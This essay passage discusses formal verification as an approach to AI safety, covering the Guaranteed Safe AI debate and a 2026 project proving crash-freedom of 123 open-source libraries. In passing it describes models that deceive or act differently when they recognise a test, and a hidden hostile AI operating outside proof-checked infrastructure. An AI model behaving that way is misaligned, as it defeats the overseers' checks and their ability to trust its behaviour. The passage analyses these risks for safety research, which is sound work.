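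Oberman used Claude to help organize and check the proofs, verified them personally, and reports no version in a proof assistant. The final step would probably be the easiest to formalize, because it only compares two fixed distributions. The earlier steps need a formal theory of how the distribution of a continuous random process changes over time.

### Defining "harmful" and "deceptive"

Oberman uses an alarm function to give each setting of the parameters a danger score, and defines the unsafe set as the settings whose score exceeds a threshold. The theorem holds for any alarm function that meets its conditions, so the paper does not have to provide one, but anyone applying the theorem to a real model would have to.

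Writing insecure code is a dangerous behaviour that is fairly easy to define. We could call a model safe if no prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can lead it to produce a program that, on some input, writes outside its own memory. Prompts, programs and inputs are all mathematical objects, so this definition is nearly precise. But language models choose tokens at random and give almost any text some tiny probability, so the definition also needs a probability below which a reply doesn't count. Checking the prompts one by one is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 prompts of this length.

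Harm is much harder to define. A reply is harmful if somebody is worse off because of it, so the definition has to account for everyone who might read the reply, everything they might do with it, and what would have happened without it. The same explanation of how a lock works can help an apprentice locksmith or a burglar. Developers could instead define a harmful reply as one that a particular classifier rates as harmful. That definition is precise, but a proof based on it would not cover harmful replies that the classifier misses.

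A definition of deception has to refer to what the model believes, so it needs a rule for reading beliefs from the numbers inside a network. No rule is known to work for every model. An alternative is to require the model to behave the same whether or not it is being observed. This requirement compares two runs of the same model, much as the stability proof for SGD compares two training runs. It is easy to state for prompts that differ only in whether they include the sentence "this is a test". However, a model might recognize a test from other clues, and the definition would have to cover all of them.

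Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Young shows that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method for solving them is known. This doesn't rule out useful proofs, since automated provers solve many large instances of the satisfiability problem, which is also NP-complete. The difficulty with harm and deception arises earlier, because they must be defined precisely before a solver can check for them.

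### The case for provable safety and its critics

Some researchers want to make proof a central part of AI safety. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that even the most intelligent AI cannot prove a false mathematical statement. People could therefore require a powerful AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. Cheap, reliable hardware would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust or understand the AI that wrote it. Supporters' examples include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted location.

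*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a general framework with three components. A safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple also set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to develop this approach.

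*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, identifies two criticisms as the most substantive. One is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argues that such methods will not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future. The other is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Omohundro replied to Dickson at length.

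They disagree about how useful a proof can be when it depends on a model of the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but the verification didn't cover defective transistors or the physics of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

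Omohundro answered that engineers have rules for building bridges, backed by long experience, and that people trust the results. A proof assistant could confirm that an AI's design follows every rule. He also argued that proofs about physical systems don't always require a detailed simulation. For example, the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring never changes, so if the energy is 2 and the spring constant is 1, the weight can never move more than 2 units from its resting point.

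Both replies are right about the model. The proof about the spring fails if somebody pushes the weight, and the proof about the bridge is only as good as the engineering rules. Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection to the whole framework. In his view, the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather examine specific threats directly.

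Dickson says supporters believe they can guarantee failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework is more flexible, since it aims for "high-assurance quantitative guarantees", which can include a bound on the probability of harm. But such a bound also depends on the world model. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model is wrong in a way that invalidates the proof. The overall bound on the probability of harm is then about 1 per cent, and further work on the proof cannot improve it.

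The scope of a property also affects whether it can be proved. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless to people would require simulating a human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A simulation of the body would also need accurate starting data. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same resolution would produce about a million times as much.

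Proving a narrower property avoids the need for these simulations. To prove that a synthesizer never makes a sequence on a given list, or one within a stated number of changes from a listed sequence, people only need to analyse the machine's control software and hardware. This guarantee would be useful, but it would not cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a program never overflows its own memory, but proving that its messages never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server would require a model of every server it might contact.

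Finally, a proof can cover either the learned model or a simpler system around it. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is probably hard to predict in detail and wanted to put provable constraints around them. He proposed that power grids, computers and other infrastructure should refuse any request from an AI that does not come with a proof that it obeys the rules. Where possible, people would also replace the AI on a particular task with simple code they can verify. This avoids analysing billions of parameters. It also makes Oberman's question less important, because the checker has to work whatever parameters training has produced.

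The checker can enforce only the rules it has been given. An AI could prove that a requested program stays within its memory limits, but it couldn't prove that a piece of advice will do no harm unless someone had defined harm. The checker also can't constrain an AI that acts outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro called the possibility of a hidden hostile AI "potentially huge" and said his long-term designs require all AIs to operate within a single proven infrastructure.

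They also disagreed about how much AI itself would help. Dickson expected AI progress to come too late to improve the models of the world on which the proofs depend. Omohundro expected AI to make proofs fast and cheap, and cited experts who thought it would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. AI has become very good at writing proofs, as Omohundro hoped, but this does not answer Dickson's objection, which was mainly about the models.

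### 123 software libraries

A large project from October 2026 shows how much can be proved when the property is precise. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The researchers included Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, who had worked on the compact proofs for small transformers.

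The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each of its tests passes an arbitrary string of bytes to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these tests succeed on every input under 64 megabytes, meaning that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

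The proofs are about compiled programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, so they do not depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives their total length as about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. The project took a few weeks. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

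The guarantee assumes that the program runs on its own in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a processor and operating system that behave as the formal model describes. According to OpenNET, it does not cover errors from multithreading, from code loaded while the program runs, or from faulty hardware. The guarantee is about crashes, so a library that passes can still return wrong answers.

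Another part of the project aimed to show that a program gives the right answers. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To find out whether the description was right, the researchers had to test the interpreter against CPython, the standard implementation, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. No proof could have replaced this comparison, because CPython has no complete formal description.

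*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from a company that sells formal verification, concludes that, in general, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems with this label can still have bugs.

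Researchers could use the same method on the software around a language model. They might prove that the program running the model never crashes, or that the program preparing the training data never passes on a document containing a phrase from a given list. Neither proof would establish how the model behaves. A model can give dangerous advice even if the program running it never crashes, and it may learn about a forbidden topic from documents that contain none of the listed phrases.

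Learned behaviour also lacks the structure that makes ordinary programs easier to verify. Programmers write loops and checks for a reason, and a proof can follow that reasoning one part at a time. The code that runs a language model is the same whether the model is honest or deceptive, and only the parameters differ. A proof about honesty would therefore have to account for what billions of parameters do together. Failures are also harder to fix. A bug in a library usually comes from particular lines of code, which a programmer can correct before retrying the proof. A prompt that makes a model misbehave does not show which parameters to change, and training on that prompt can alter the model's behaviour on others.
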